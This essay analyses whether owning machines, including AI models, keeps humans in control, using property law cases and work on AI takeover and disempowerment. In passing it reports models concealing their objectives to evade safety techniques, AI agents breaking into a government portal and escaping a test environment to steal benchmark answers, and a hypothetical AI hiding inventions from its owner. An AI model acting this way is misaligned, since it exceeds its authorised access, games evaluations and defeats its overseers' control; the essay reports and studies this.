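# Ownership, Possession and Lasting Control of the Machines a Civilisation Depends On

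## The question and the argument from ownership

Owning a machine means having a legal right to use it, keep others from using it, take what it earns, and sell or scrap it. Lawyers call this right title. Possession and control are matters of fact. A person possesses a machine by holding it and intending to keep others out, and controls it by determining what it does and being able to stop it. A farmer with a tractor in the barn has title, possession and control, and little reason to distinguish them. They separate when an owner keeps a machine in someone else's building or sends it out of reach, and they may separate further now that some machines choose their own steps towards a goal. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether a society that could not do without such machines would stay in control of them because it owned them.

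Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, faces this difficulty on the scale of a single firm. It owns Claude, and its contract with Elon Musk's SpaceX, one of its suppliers of computing power, doesn't change that. But a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until chips run it, and other companies own most of those chips. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies own the data centres and processors that Claude runs on. Anthropic has promised them and other suppliers at least $475 billion for future computing.

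Anthropic also relies on the models it owns. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before first selling shares to the public, it told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do an increasing amount of its research, including safety research. It warned that if the models behaved in unintended ways during that work, the result could be "models operating outside of our intended controls", a risk highlighted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies use a prospectus to list what might go wrong, so the warning does not show that anything has. But Anthropic said more definitely that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives.

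### Two ways of not possessing a machine

An owner can lack possession because someone else has it. Anthropic is in this position, which depends on contract and bargaining. Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk added that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, a condition that Fortune (2026) did not find in the press release. But under the terms Anthropic filed in October, neither side can give notice before January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX has its own reason to keep the machines running, since Anthropic brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic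 is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026). An owner in this position can at least pay the possessor, sue it, or leave it for a competitor.

An owner can also lack possession when nobody has it, because the machine runs itself. The communications satellite Galaxy 15 came close to this in 2010. On April 5 it stopped responding to its owner, the satellite operator Intelsat, and began to drift along its orbit 36,000 kilometres up with its transmitters still on. Over nearly four weeks Intelsat sent it between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without effect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite goes rogue, threatens other spacecraft*. An attempt to shut it down also failed, as Space.com reported in *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*. Intelsat still had all its rights over the satellite, but those rights hold against people, and no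 person was keeping the satellite from it.

Intelsat regained control of Galaxy 15 in late December. The satellite's solar panels had turned away from the sun, so its battery ran down and it restarted in a state that accepted commands, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. A firmware fault had apparently caused the problem. Galaxy 15 had no goals, but if an AI system worked to keep itself powered, its owner could not regain control by waiting for the power to run out. AI agents already act on computer systems that their owners neither own nor possess. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal and reached non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

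### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting owners to stay in charge starts from capital, the economists' word for whatever is productive besides human labour. Land, factories, chips, robots and AI models are all capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a barber's chair and scissors, which earn nothing without a barber. That would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can pursue goals over long periods. The barber could then be a machine, which would also be capital and have an owner. People whose labour no longer earned much could still live on the income from their property.

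Unlike scissors, however, AGI by definition pursues goals. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match those its makers or owners intend. Legal title does not affect alignment, since a company owns a badly aligned model as fully as a well aligned one. The argument from ownership therefore has to connect a legal fact about machines to a practical one, and it uses five premises to do so.

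1. Title stays attached to the machines.
2. Owners can direct what they own.
3. Owners can afford to stop a machine that misbehaves.
4. Others, including the machines, respect the owners' claims.
5. The owners' share of wealth does not shrink to nothing.

Therefore humans keep control.

People seldom state the argument premise by premise. Trammell and Patel largely assume the first and fourth premises when they conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will end up with whoever is wealthiest when AI takes over the work, or with their heirs. Their subject is inequality, and they do not claim that the owners would control the machines. The AI researcher Beren Millidge denies the fifth premise in a reply to the view that humanity could live as a class of rentiers and stay in charge. Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies* attacks the fourth.

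The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. The second failed in the case of Galaxy 15, a satellite that did not carry out commands from its owner, Intelsat. Intelsat remained the owner, and it could do without the satellite because it had a spare in orbit, Galaxy 12, to which it moved the customers. Rival operators did not seize the drifting satellite, but worked with Intelsat to steer their own satellites out of its way. Intelsat's share hardly changed by any measure.

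The first premise can fail just because the machines multiply. Suppose a company's robots build more robots, those build others, and after some generations the law does not determine who owns the newest ones. The company may still have full control of its original robots and hold as much land and as many patents as before. But if the newest robots run the power grid, controlling the old ones is of little use to the company.

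The third premise is separate from the second because an owner may have a working off switch but lose too much by using it. SpaceX will be entitled to end its agreements with Anthropic after giving notice, but it would give up roughly a third of its revenue unless another customer took the computers. That loss would fall on one company, which could look for another customer. If a country's hospitals, ports and food supply all ran on the same AI system, the right to switch it off might be close to worthless until a substitute existed.

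The fourth premise concerns everyone other than the owner, because the owner counts on them not to take the machines. Governments, thieves and foreign armies can take even obedient machines with working switches. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. With AGI, the owner also counts on the restraint of the machines themselves. The premise then overlaps with the second, since a machine that does whatever its owner directs will also respect the owner's claim, but the overlap doesn't extend to machines that belong to a rival or to nobody.

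As for the fifth, some arithmetic shows how owners could lose while getting richer. Suppose people own everything at the start and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the world's total wealth grows by 10%, with the difference going to machines that can hold property or to firms with no human owner. After *t* years the human share is (1.05/1.10)^*t*. In fifty years people are more than eleven times richer and own about a tenth of the total. In a hundred they are about 130 times richer and own less than one percent. The growth rates are invented, but any lasting gap of this kind would have the same effect. People's property titles are all intact and the machines they own all obey them, but someone or something else controls nearly all the machines, and people can expect to be outbid in any contest over resources.

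Humans would not necessarily lose control if a premise failed. Machines that shared human goals closely enough might go on serving people who had no legal claim on them. But they would do so because they were aligned, not because people owned them.

### Living well and staying in charge

The conclusion that humans keep control is easily confused with the weaker claim that they keep living well. Humans are disempowered when they lose effective influence over their future, which can happen with or without violence, and even while they live in comfort. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates three forms of disempowerment. Domination is AI systems having illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is people losing the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do. Disenfranchisement is humans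 losing their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but the three forms are just as useful for describing a loss of control without any such seizure.

Prosperity protects people only against incapacitation. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems hold the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. No one is poor or coerced, but humans have no say in nearly everything that happens. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because the choice of word is hard to separate from a judgement about how bad the situation is. The word matters less for the argument from ownership, because these humans have kept their property and the income from it but do not control the machines on which most of civilisation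 runs.

Bales uses a distinction elsewhere in the paper that helps to explain why the two results get mixed up. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without another losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves everyone else healthier. Power-over is the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not. Bales faults a quick argument for human disempowerment for treating AI systems' power-to as if it were power over people. The argument from ownership can make the same mistake about humans' power over machines. Wealth is power-to, so having a great deal of it would not show that humans had power over the machines that produce it.

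Companies deliberately separate the claim to profits from control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, that carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no votes except where the law requires them. A single Class F share, for an entity that the founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. Class N holders will benefit if Anthropic does well, but they will have almost no vote on what it builds. They can accept this because courts enforce their claim to the money. Humans living on the income of machines they did not direct would want similar protection for their claim, and the fourth premise assumes that they would have it.

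Prosperity also doesn't require all five premises in full. Owners don't need to direct a machine as long as it pays, or to be able to stop it as long as it has no reason to stop paying. Galaxy 15 kept serving customers for a while after it stopped responding to commands, and Intelsat at first did not think the fault terribly serious, according to The Space Review. The fifth premise isn't needed in full either, since in the arithmetic above people grow richer every year as their share disappears. That leaves the first and fourth premises, title and respect for it. People who had only those would be comfortable for as long as the machines, or whoever did direct them, let the income continue. On one view of domination that Bales discusses, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, an illegitimate power to stop that income dominates people even if no one ever uses it.

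Bales is cautious about how likely any of this is. The most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems that are far more capable than people and have long-term, large-scale goals, and Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. A powerful AI system might also have reasons to trade with people instead of using force, since force invites retaliation and humans could find allies among other AI systems. These are stronger reasons to doubt a violent takeover than a peaceful loss of control, because people could keep trading with AI systems even as their own share shrinks and they become too dependent on the machines to turn them off.

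Another gap in the argument is that its premises are about owners, while its conclusion is about humans. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense happens to humanity as a species, so a world in which a single person owned and commanded every machine would not qualify. The argument from ownership would succeed in that world, because one human would have kept control.

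## Ownership, possession and control as three separate relations

Lawyers usually treat ownership as a bundle of rights that an owner can split up and hand out. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré's essay *Ownership* (1961) contains the best-known list, which has eleven "incidents" of full ownership. The owner has the right to possess the thing, use it, manage it (decide who else may use it and how), take the income from it, and sell, consume or destroy it. The owner is also protected against having it taken away and can leave it to someone at death, and the ownership has no end date. Two of the incidents are burdens, since the owner must not use the thing to harm others and may lose it to creditors. The eleventh is residuarity, which means that when a lesser right such as a lease ends, whatever it covered goes back to the owner.

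Residuarity explains how someone can own a machine for decades without touching it. An aircraft lessor can give up the use of a plane for ten years and remain its owner, because the right to use it returns to the lessor when the lease ends. (Economists have a related concept, residual control rights, which are rights to make decisions that no contract has settled.) But all eleven incidents are rights or duties between people. A farmer's right to manage a tractor means that the neighbours may not give orders to its driver, but it doesn't give the farmer physical control of the tractor.

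Roman lawyers called the two conditions of possession *corpus*, holding the thing, and *animus*, intending to keep others out. A dinner guest sitting on a chair meets only the first condition. A thief driving away in someone's car meets both, so he possesses it. English law protects possessors who are not owners. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice kept the stones. The court made the goldsmith pay, because the boy's claim was good against everyone except the true owner.

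Control consists of two powers, determining what a machine does and stopping it, and someone can have one without the other. Someone with the key to a factory's fuse box can stop every robot inside without being able to make any of them weld. A possessor may also lack control. In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, the English judge Butcher (2025) recalled the case of the *Bamburi*, a ship that stayed in its owners' hands while the Iraqi authorities forbade all merchant ships to move. The court in that case decided that the owners had lost possession within the meaning of their insurance policy, because they had wholly lost the "free use and disposal" of the ship. Lawyers sometimes use "possession" in this wider sense, which includes control, but on the narrower definition the owners still possessed the ship and had lost control of it.

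### Leases, bailment and why possession often wins

Owners often give up possession because they benefit from doing so. Bailment is the handing over of goods to someone who must later return them or deal with them as agreed. A customer who leaves a suit at a dry cleaner's keeps the title and gives the cleaner possession. The cleaner may also gain a lien, the right to keep someone's property until they pay what they owe. Mondaq's *Do service providers have a lien over data* gives this example. A lease of a machine is a bailment for a fixed period in return for rent. The owner usually has no right to take the machine back until the period ends or the customer breaks the terms, so until then title amounts to a claim to the rent and to the machine's eventual return.

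The difficulty arises when the lease ends and the machine isn't returned. The possessor can simply keep using it, while the owner has to find the machine, find a court with authority over whoever has it, win there, and then find officials who will enforce the order. The owner must complete every step to recover the machine, which wears out in the meantime. Under the Limitation Act 1980, an English owner generally has six years to sue someone who wrongly keeps their goods, after which the owner also loses title, although a thief gets no benefit from this rule. So even the first premise of the argument from ownership, that title stays attached to the machines, may depend on owners acting in time.

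### The leased aircraft that stayed in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, at least 400 airliners that Western companies had leased to Russian airlines were on Russian territory, according to Quadrant Chambers' *Russian Aviation*. The lessors ended the leases and demanded the planes back. AerCap, an Irish lessor, had terminated all its Russian leases by 10 March, as Butcher recounted. Under those leases, the airlines no longer had lawful possession, but the planes were still at the same airports with the same crews.

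A Russian ban on exporting aircraft took effect on 10 March too. Within two weeks, new rules allowed the government to register the planes in Russia without the lessors' consent. Russia had a strong reason to keep them, since foreign-made aircraft carried about 95% of its airline passengers. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told legislators on 22 March that Western firms would not service the planes, or even release them, because "we took someone else's property". In June he said on television that Russia had not expropriated anything, and that the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into special accounts. The two statements can be reconciled because Russia had kept the aircraft but left the title with the lessors.

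The lessors tried hard to get their planes back, but succeeded almost only where an airline cooperated or a plane was already abroad at the time of the invasion. One airline, Azur, told AerCap that after landing in Egypt it would "pull some of the circuit plugs" and report a technical fault, so that AerCap could have the plane arrested. This worked, but AerCap still had to wait until its representatives met the Egyptian aviation minister in October. In Sri Lanka, AerCap obtained a court order against an Aeroflot plane on the day it landed, 2 June 2022. Russia threatened to withdraw an arrangement for supplying the country with oil and gas, and Aeroflot announced that it would stop flying there. Four days later the authorities let the plane go, even though AerCap had both the title and the court order.

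The lessors then claimed on their insurance. The trial covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for over $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's *Summary Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). Butcher had to decide whether the lessors had "lost" planes that they still owned and everyone could locate. He held on 11 June 2025 that a plane was lost if its lessor had more likely than not lost possession for the rest of the plane's commercial life. By that test, the export ban caused the loss on 10 March 2022, so the insurers that covered war risks had to pay. AerCap won $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026). It had sought about $2 billion under a broader clause (Insurance Journal, 2026).

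The war-risk insurers had argued that owners who could still sell or lease their planes had not been deprived of them. Butcher disagreed, comparing the planes to a stolen car. The car's owner can still sell the title for whatever a buyer will pay, but cannot hand over the car or get it back by selling the title. Some lessors had transferred title to their aircraft in settlements, but Butcher did not think this showed that they had never lost the planes.

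That point is not settled, because on 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave the insurers permission to challenge the ruling on every ground they had put forward, including whether the aircraft were lost at all. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026), one of their arguments is that the lessors could dispose of the planes at market value through settlements, and so were not completely deprived of them. The court ordered a five-day hearing but had not fixed a date by mid-April. The lessors have also claimed on the insurance that the airlines had arranged. Reinsurers planned to argue at a separate trial that Russian law prevents the lessors from claiming directly on that insurance, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

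The appeal will not bring the planes back, even if it succeeds. 4 Pump Court (2025) noted that most of them were still in Russia carrying passengers in June 2025. The lessors' title was worth a great deal, but its value came from insurance contracts and from London courts that would enforce them. A society that owned its machines on these terms could receive large compensation for losing them, as long as there was someone to pay it.

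### The farm machines that would not start

The lessors did have a legal means of stopping the aircraft, because a plane may not fly without a certificate of airworthiness. On 12 March 2022 Bermuda, where many of the planes were registered, suspended the certificates of those operating in Russia. On the basis of such suspensions, AerCap asked foreign aviation authorities to ground its planes, but some authorities let them leave. Inside Russia the suspensions had no effect, because a new law allowed the Russian authorities to issue their own certificates.

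That spring, according to CTV News' *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, which carried CNN's reporting, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and the machines' GPS units showed where they went. When the troops tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely, using a built-in feature.

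CNN relied on one unnamed contact in Melitopol for most of this. DW added some support, reporting that the Swedish manufacturer Vaderstad, which had some equipment stolen, also said the machines had been locked. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* noted that none of the reports identified the person or company that sent the command.

The lock stopped the takers from harvesting with the machines, whereas the aircraft lessors couldn't stop the use of their planes. It didn't get the machines back to the dealership. The takers could still sell them for parts, and the contact told CNN that they seemed to have found consultants who were trying to bypass the lock. Someone outside Chechnya could still stop the machines, but for the time being no one anywhere could make them work. An off switch like this is a good defence against people who want to use a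 machine, but it would help less if the owner needed to use it too.

The owner of a machine may not control its remote lock. DW reported that John Deere's software licence does not allow users or independent mechanics to modify its machines' software, and that some critics argue the vehicles could be disabled for any reason. A farmer may therefore own a tractor and keep it in the barn while a company controls whether it runs.

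### Models that people rent or download

A customer who rents an AI model through the cloud sends it instructions and receives the results. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, stay in a data centre. The customer neither owns nor possesses the model, but has a fair amount of control over what it does on a given task and can stop the task. The developer decides what the model will refuse to do and can change or withdraw it. The data centre's operator can turn off the chips it runs on. In Anthropic's case the developer and the operator are often different companies, so three parties can each stop the model's work for the customer, though only the developer owns the model.

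When the model acts as an agent inside the customer's account with a shop, bank or other online platform, that platform becomes a fourth party. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that a platform's power to refuse such agents is a form of control separate from owning either the account or the agent. A platform may let a user book a flight by hand but refuse to let the user's agent book it. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access for agents that meet checkable standards, including that the user has authorised the agent and can revoke that authority, and letting platforms exclude all others.

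Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a full copy, run it on their own chips and train it further, for instance to stop it refusing requests. The developer may keep whatever copyright it has and attach a licence with conditions, but it cannot switch off the copies and may not know who has them. Nobody controls all the copies, because each user controls only one or a few.

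The three relations fell to different parties in each of the four cases:

| Case | Title | Possession | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western-leased aircraft in Russia after 10 March 2022 | The lessors, except where they later sold it | Russian airlines | The airlines, within limits that the Russian government set |
| Farm machines from Melitopol | Presumably the dealership or its suppliers | The people who took them | Whoever worked the lock could stop them; the takers could not run them |
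| Model rented through the cloud | The developer, as far as anyone can own a model | The data centre's operator, which holds the chips | The customer directs tasks; the developer and the operator can stop them |
| Model with published weights | The developer keeps any copyright; users own their chips | Each user holds the chips that store a copy | Each user, over that user's copies only |

The possession column records where the aircraft and the harvesters were. For the two models, it records who had the chips, because it is doubtful that anyone can possess the model itself.

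### Why software strains the idea of possession

English law traditionally sorted personal property into two kinds. Things in possession are tangible, like a tractor. Things in action are rights a person can enforce only by going to court, like a debt. A computer file fits neither description well, and English judges have been reluctant to treat it as something a person can possess.

The leading case is *OBG v Allan* (2007), which Cotter (2026) recounts in *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor*. Receivers whose appointment turned out to be invalid took over a company in good faith, along with the money that others owed it under contracts. The company sued them for conversion, the civil wrong of dealing with someone else's goods as if they were one's own. Good faith is no defence to conversion, and a majority of the House of Lords thought it too drastic to extend such a strict rule to intangible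 things, so they confined it to tangible goods.

The Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to data in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Your Response managed a database for a publisher, Datateam, and withheld access until Datateam paid outstanding fees. A district judge had accepted that Your Response could hold the database as security, much as it could have held paper records. Lord Justice Moore-Bick had some sympathy for that view but rejected it, according to CMS's *Tangible vs intangible*. Under the ruling, as summarised in Mondaq's *Intangible property*, a person can have practical control over information but not the physical control that possession requires. Pinsent Masons reported that Your Response had broken its contract by refusing to supply a copy.

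A cloud company would face the same problem if an AI developer didn't pay its bill. It could turn off the chips it owned, and its contract might give it other remedies. But if courts treated the developer's model weights like that database, the company could not hold them until the bill was paid, as a dry cleaner can with a suit.

Parliament has since moved towards treating control as a substitute for possession. The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 deals with papers such as bills of lading, which entitle whoever holds them to collect a ship's cargo. People can now possess an electronic version, provided that a reliable system prevents more than one person at a time from exercising control over it, so that it behaves like a single sheet of paper. People acting jointly count as one person.

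The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* is broader and much vaguer. Under its main provision, a thing can be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, Parliament based the Act closely on a draft by the Commission, which recommends legal reforms and wanted to remove lingering doubts about assets such as crypto-tokens. Judges still have to work out which things qualify and what their owners can do when someone takes them.

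A dispute over bitcoin soon tested this. A man sued his estranged wife, alleging that she had secretly recorded him to learn the 24 words that gave access to his bitcoin, and had then moved 2,323 bitcoin worth at least £160 million. She denied any involvement. The judge, Cotter, noted in the March 2026 judgment that both sides accepted that bitcoin is property. According to 2BR, Cotter nevertheless struck out the claim for conversion, because intangible property cannot be converted, but let a claim for trespass to goods continue over the physical device that held the man's access codes and the recovery words that went with it. The man could also pursue other claims, such as breach of confidence. But although the law recognised him as an owner, he could not sue for conversion, the simple remedy available to the owner of a stolen tractor.

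Lawyers also use "control" more narrowly for a digital asset than for a machine. The Law Commission defined it as the ability to exclude people from the asset or let them in, and to put the asset to the uses of which it is capable, according to JD Supra's *Law Commission's final report on digital assets*. A panel of lawyers and technologists has since described how people exercise this control in practice. They may hold a private key themselves, rely on a program that carries out fixed rules, or leave the asset with an exchange or custodian, according to Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026). In each case, control serves the same function as possession of physical goods.

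That kind of control is enough for bitcoin, which does nothing by itself, but an AI model can act. A company could keep everyone else away from its model, run it whenever it liked, and still get behaviour it had tried to prevent. It would have control in the Law Commission's sense, and a court could use this to help decide who owned the model. But the second premise of the argument from ownership is that owners can direct what they own. That requires control over the model's behaviour, which a court cannot give an owner by deciding who has the key.

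### What the owner of a model's weights has

A company that owns a model has several separate rights, none quite like owning a tractor. While it keeps the weights secret, it can sue people who take or use them in breach of confidence. SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* points out that English courts have generally refused to treat information itself as property, though they may treat confidentiality as a kind of intellectual property. Once the weights are public, the company cannot make them confidential again by winning a lawsuit against whoever leaked them.

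Copyright would survive publication, since it is a right to prevent copying. But it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, because a training process, not a human author, sets the numbers. The company has a better claim to copyright in the code that its staff wrote. Its contracts with employees, customers and cloud suppliers can also specify exactly what copying is forbidden, but they bind only those who agreed to them.

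If the company bought the chips and keeps them in its own building, it has ordinary title and possession, and a thief who carried one off would be liable for conversion. A thief who only copied the weights would probably not be liable for it. The company would still have its working file and might not notice for months that someone else had a copy. Even if it found the thief and a court ordered the copy deleted, it would be hard to prove that no other copy existed, whereas an aircraft lessor can count its missing planes.

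The 2025 Act might eventually help, but weights fit awkwardly into the new kind of property. Crypto-tokens suit it because they are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a token prevents another's, whereas any number of people can use the same weights at once. Even if a court decided that a company owns its weights as property, it could still have to explain what the company lost when someone copied them.

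For a developer that rents its chips, as Anthropic largely does, owning a model consists of holding a trade secret, perhaps a copyright, and promises from the companies that run it. These can be extremely valuable, but each is a claim against a person or company, so the owner would have no one to sue if nobody admitted to running a copy.

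## Who owns a machine that has escaped, copied itself or lost its owner

The lessors whose aircraft stayed in Russia kept their title because everyone knew whose planes they were. The first premise of the argument from ownership, that title stays attached to the machines, is harder to defend when a machine leaves by itself or its owner can't be identified. Courts have decided very little about runaway software, but lawyers dealing with animals that wandered off worked out long ago when people stop owning something that has left them.

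### Foxes, pigeons and geese

The emperor Justinian issued a law textbook in the sixth century, and judges have cited its rules on animals ever since. Under *Justinian's Institutes* (1932), in S. P. Scott's translation, nobody owns a wild animal until someone catches it. The captor owns it while it remains in custody, but loses ownership once it is out of sight or would be difficult to pursue. After that, it belongs to whoever catches it next. Pigeons and half-tamed deer count as wild, but if they habitually go away and come back, their keeper owns them until they give up the habit. Geese and chickens are not wild, so their owner still owns them however far they fly, and anyone who holds on to them for gain is a thief.

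Suppose a company runs an AI agent on rented servers, and the agent moves to another firm's servers and stops responding. If courts treated the agent as a wild animal, the company would lose title at about the time it lost control, and whoever secured the agent next would own it. Under the pigeon rule, the company would still own an agent that worked on other people's computers as long as the agent kept reporting back for instructions, and would lose title once it had clearly stopped. Under the goose rule, the company would own the agent wherever it went, but this would not help the company get it back.

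Only the goose rule fully supports the first premise. Under the other two rules, title depends on the machine staying in custody or coming back, so title can't be what ensures that it stays or returns.

According to *Justinian's Institutes*, a swarm of bees that settles in a tree doesn't belong to the tree's owner until that person shuts it in a hive. By the same reasoning, the firm whose servers the agent reached would not own it merely because it was there.

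Courts also had to decide what counts as catching something. In *Pierson v Post*, which New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided in 1805, Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The majority held that pursuit alone gave Post no right to the fox. A hunter had to bring an animal under "certain control", for instance by trapping it securely, or by mortally wounding it and continuing the chase. The majority wanted a clear rule because it expected endless quarrels if people could sue over animals they had only chased. Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that foxes were a menace to farmers and that nobody would keep hounds if a stranger could take the fox at the last moment. Under the majority's rule, an engineer who had tracked a runaway agent for a month would lose it to anyone who locked it down first.

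Two American courts later disagreed about which rule to apply to valuable animals bred in captivity. In *Reese v. Hughes* (1926), decided by the Mississippi Supreme Court, a silver fox gnawed its way out of a pen and a man killed it at least twelve miles away. Although the court assumed that the breeder had identified the hide, the breeder lost because foxes are wild by nature and this one had shown no habit of returning. In *E. A. Stephens & Co. v. Albers* (1927), the Supreme Court of Colorado decided for the owner of a silver fox that had escaped over a fence and been shot by a rancher the next evening. The court thought the old rule unsuited to an established industry, and noted that the fur dealer who bought the pelt could have seen the identifying tattoos in the fox's ears.

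AI developers would cite the Colorado case, since their models are expensive to make and do not occur in nature. They could also point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a benchmark. The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), consider OpenAI the obvious company for Hugging Face to sue. But that concerns liability, which the Colorado court treated separately from ownership. In the court's example, someone who carries a rattlesnake into a neighbour's house must pay if it bites a child, but has no claim against another neighbour who kills the snake after it escapes. A developer might therefore have to pay for harm done by an agent it no longer owns.

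### When the machine is in two places

The comparison with animals fails once the machine copies itself. An escaped fox is no longer in its pen, but an AI model can run on its owner's servers and on a stranger's at the same time. The rules for animals depend on there being one animal to hold or lose, and on its captor shutting everyone else out, as Pierson did by taking the only fox. If a model had copied itself eleven times, ten people could each capture a copy and the eleventh would still be at large.

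One response is to treat a machine's copies like an animal's offspring, which generally belong to the mother's owner. While the fox case was pending, Colorado's legislature passed a law permanently protecting owners' title to escaped fur animals and their young. The Supreme Court of Colorado was glad not to have to apply it. The law seemed to cover muskrats, which could multiply by 1,500% a year and breed with wild ones, and it gave no official the job of sorting the offspring.

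Copies of a model are easier to recognise than young muskrats, because they start out identical. But people can train them further or merge them with models from other developers. Cowen and Pearson add that it is often unclear what counts as a single agent. An agent is basically a short program that repeatedly calls a model. One program can call several models, and many programs can call the same model. A developer might have good title to a model and still be unable to tell which of the agents using it were its own.

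### Fagan's rules for machines with and without a known maker

The law professor Frank Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that existing property law can assign an owner to almost any autonomous AI. Which rule applies depends on whether anyone can trace the AI to the person or company it came from. If they can, Fagan generally applies accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most prominently connected to. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a sum of money owns the interest it earns. If no one can trace the AI, Fagan usually prefers first possession, which makes the first person to take control of it the owner.

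Fagan was responding partly to a Bloomberg column by Cowen, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted as *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023). Cowen pointed out that autonomous agents can create further agents, and concluded that many of these would have no owner to whom a government could assign their income. Fagan replies that somebody wrote the first program in every such chain. If a company makes an algorithm in 2025 and that algorithm creates another a century later, the company should own the new one if the company still exists and people can trace the link. If the company has dissolved, whoever first takes possession of the new algorithm can claim it.

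Fagan tests accession on a hypothetical company, Parent, Inc., which builds a tool called Orphan AI to search patents for gaps that new inventions could fill. Parent tells it only to generate profit. Orphan AI then creates a second tool, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on inventions it never reported to Parent. Fagan notes that existing law would probably not let an AI form a company with no people behind it, but assumes for the example that it could. Fagan concludes that Parent should own Orphan, Inc. and everything it earns, even though Parent did not ask for the new tool or know about it.

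None of the traditional kinds of accession quite fits. A calf needs its mother and a crop needs its soil, whereas an autonomous AI may need nothing more from its maker. The closest match Fagan finds is the rule that goods two people have mixed together belong to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Parent supplied Orphan AI itself, without which there would have been nothing to sell. But David Hume suggested that one part of a compound object may count for more because its existence is "more separate and independent", and Fagan concedes that this would favour Orphan. Fagan breaks the tie on economic grounds, arguing that companies would invest less in building such tools if they could not keep what the tools produced.

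This reason for giving title to the maker is weaker when the maker has lost track of an AI by accident. Fagan argues that an accident nobody expected can't have discouraged the maker from building the AI, so the law can let someone else have it. But if escapes became routine, makers would expect them, and giving lost systems to their finders could discourage some development, at least where the makers could otherwise have recovered them. In Fagan's figures, an AI worth 100 is worth only 90 to a maker who expects a 10% chance of losing it, so that maker would not spend 91 to build it.

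For Fagan, who should own an untraceable AI also depends on where it is. If it sits on a firm's private server that outsiders can't reach, it very probably came from inside the firm, and Fagan would give it to the firm by accession. That inference no longer holds if the AI has moved to a large cloud service such as Amazon's. Amazon did nothing to attract the AI, doesn't control it and has no special reason to improve it. Fagan would therefore give it to the first party to obtain decrypted access, because such access is easy to verify. American law and cloud contracts currently forbid breaking in to get that access, so both would have to change before anyone could lawfully claim an AI this way.

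### Owners who give up title on purpose

An owner may also renounce ownership of a machine to avoid tax. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *At what rate should we tax AI workers?* (2023), Cowen asked why anyone would own an AI agent and pay tax if agents without owners could work tax-free. A person could program an agent to do their bidding, renounce ownership and keep using it. This works only if the agent continues to serve them once they no longer own it, so Cowen expected better alignment to make the tax problem worse.

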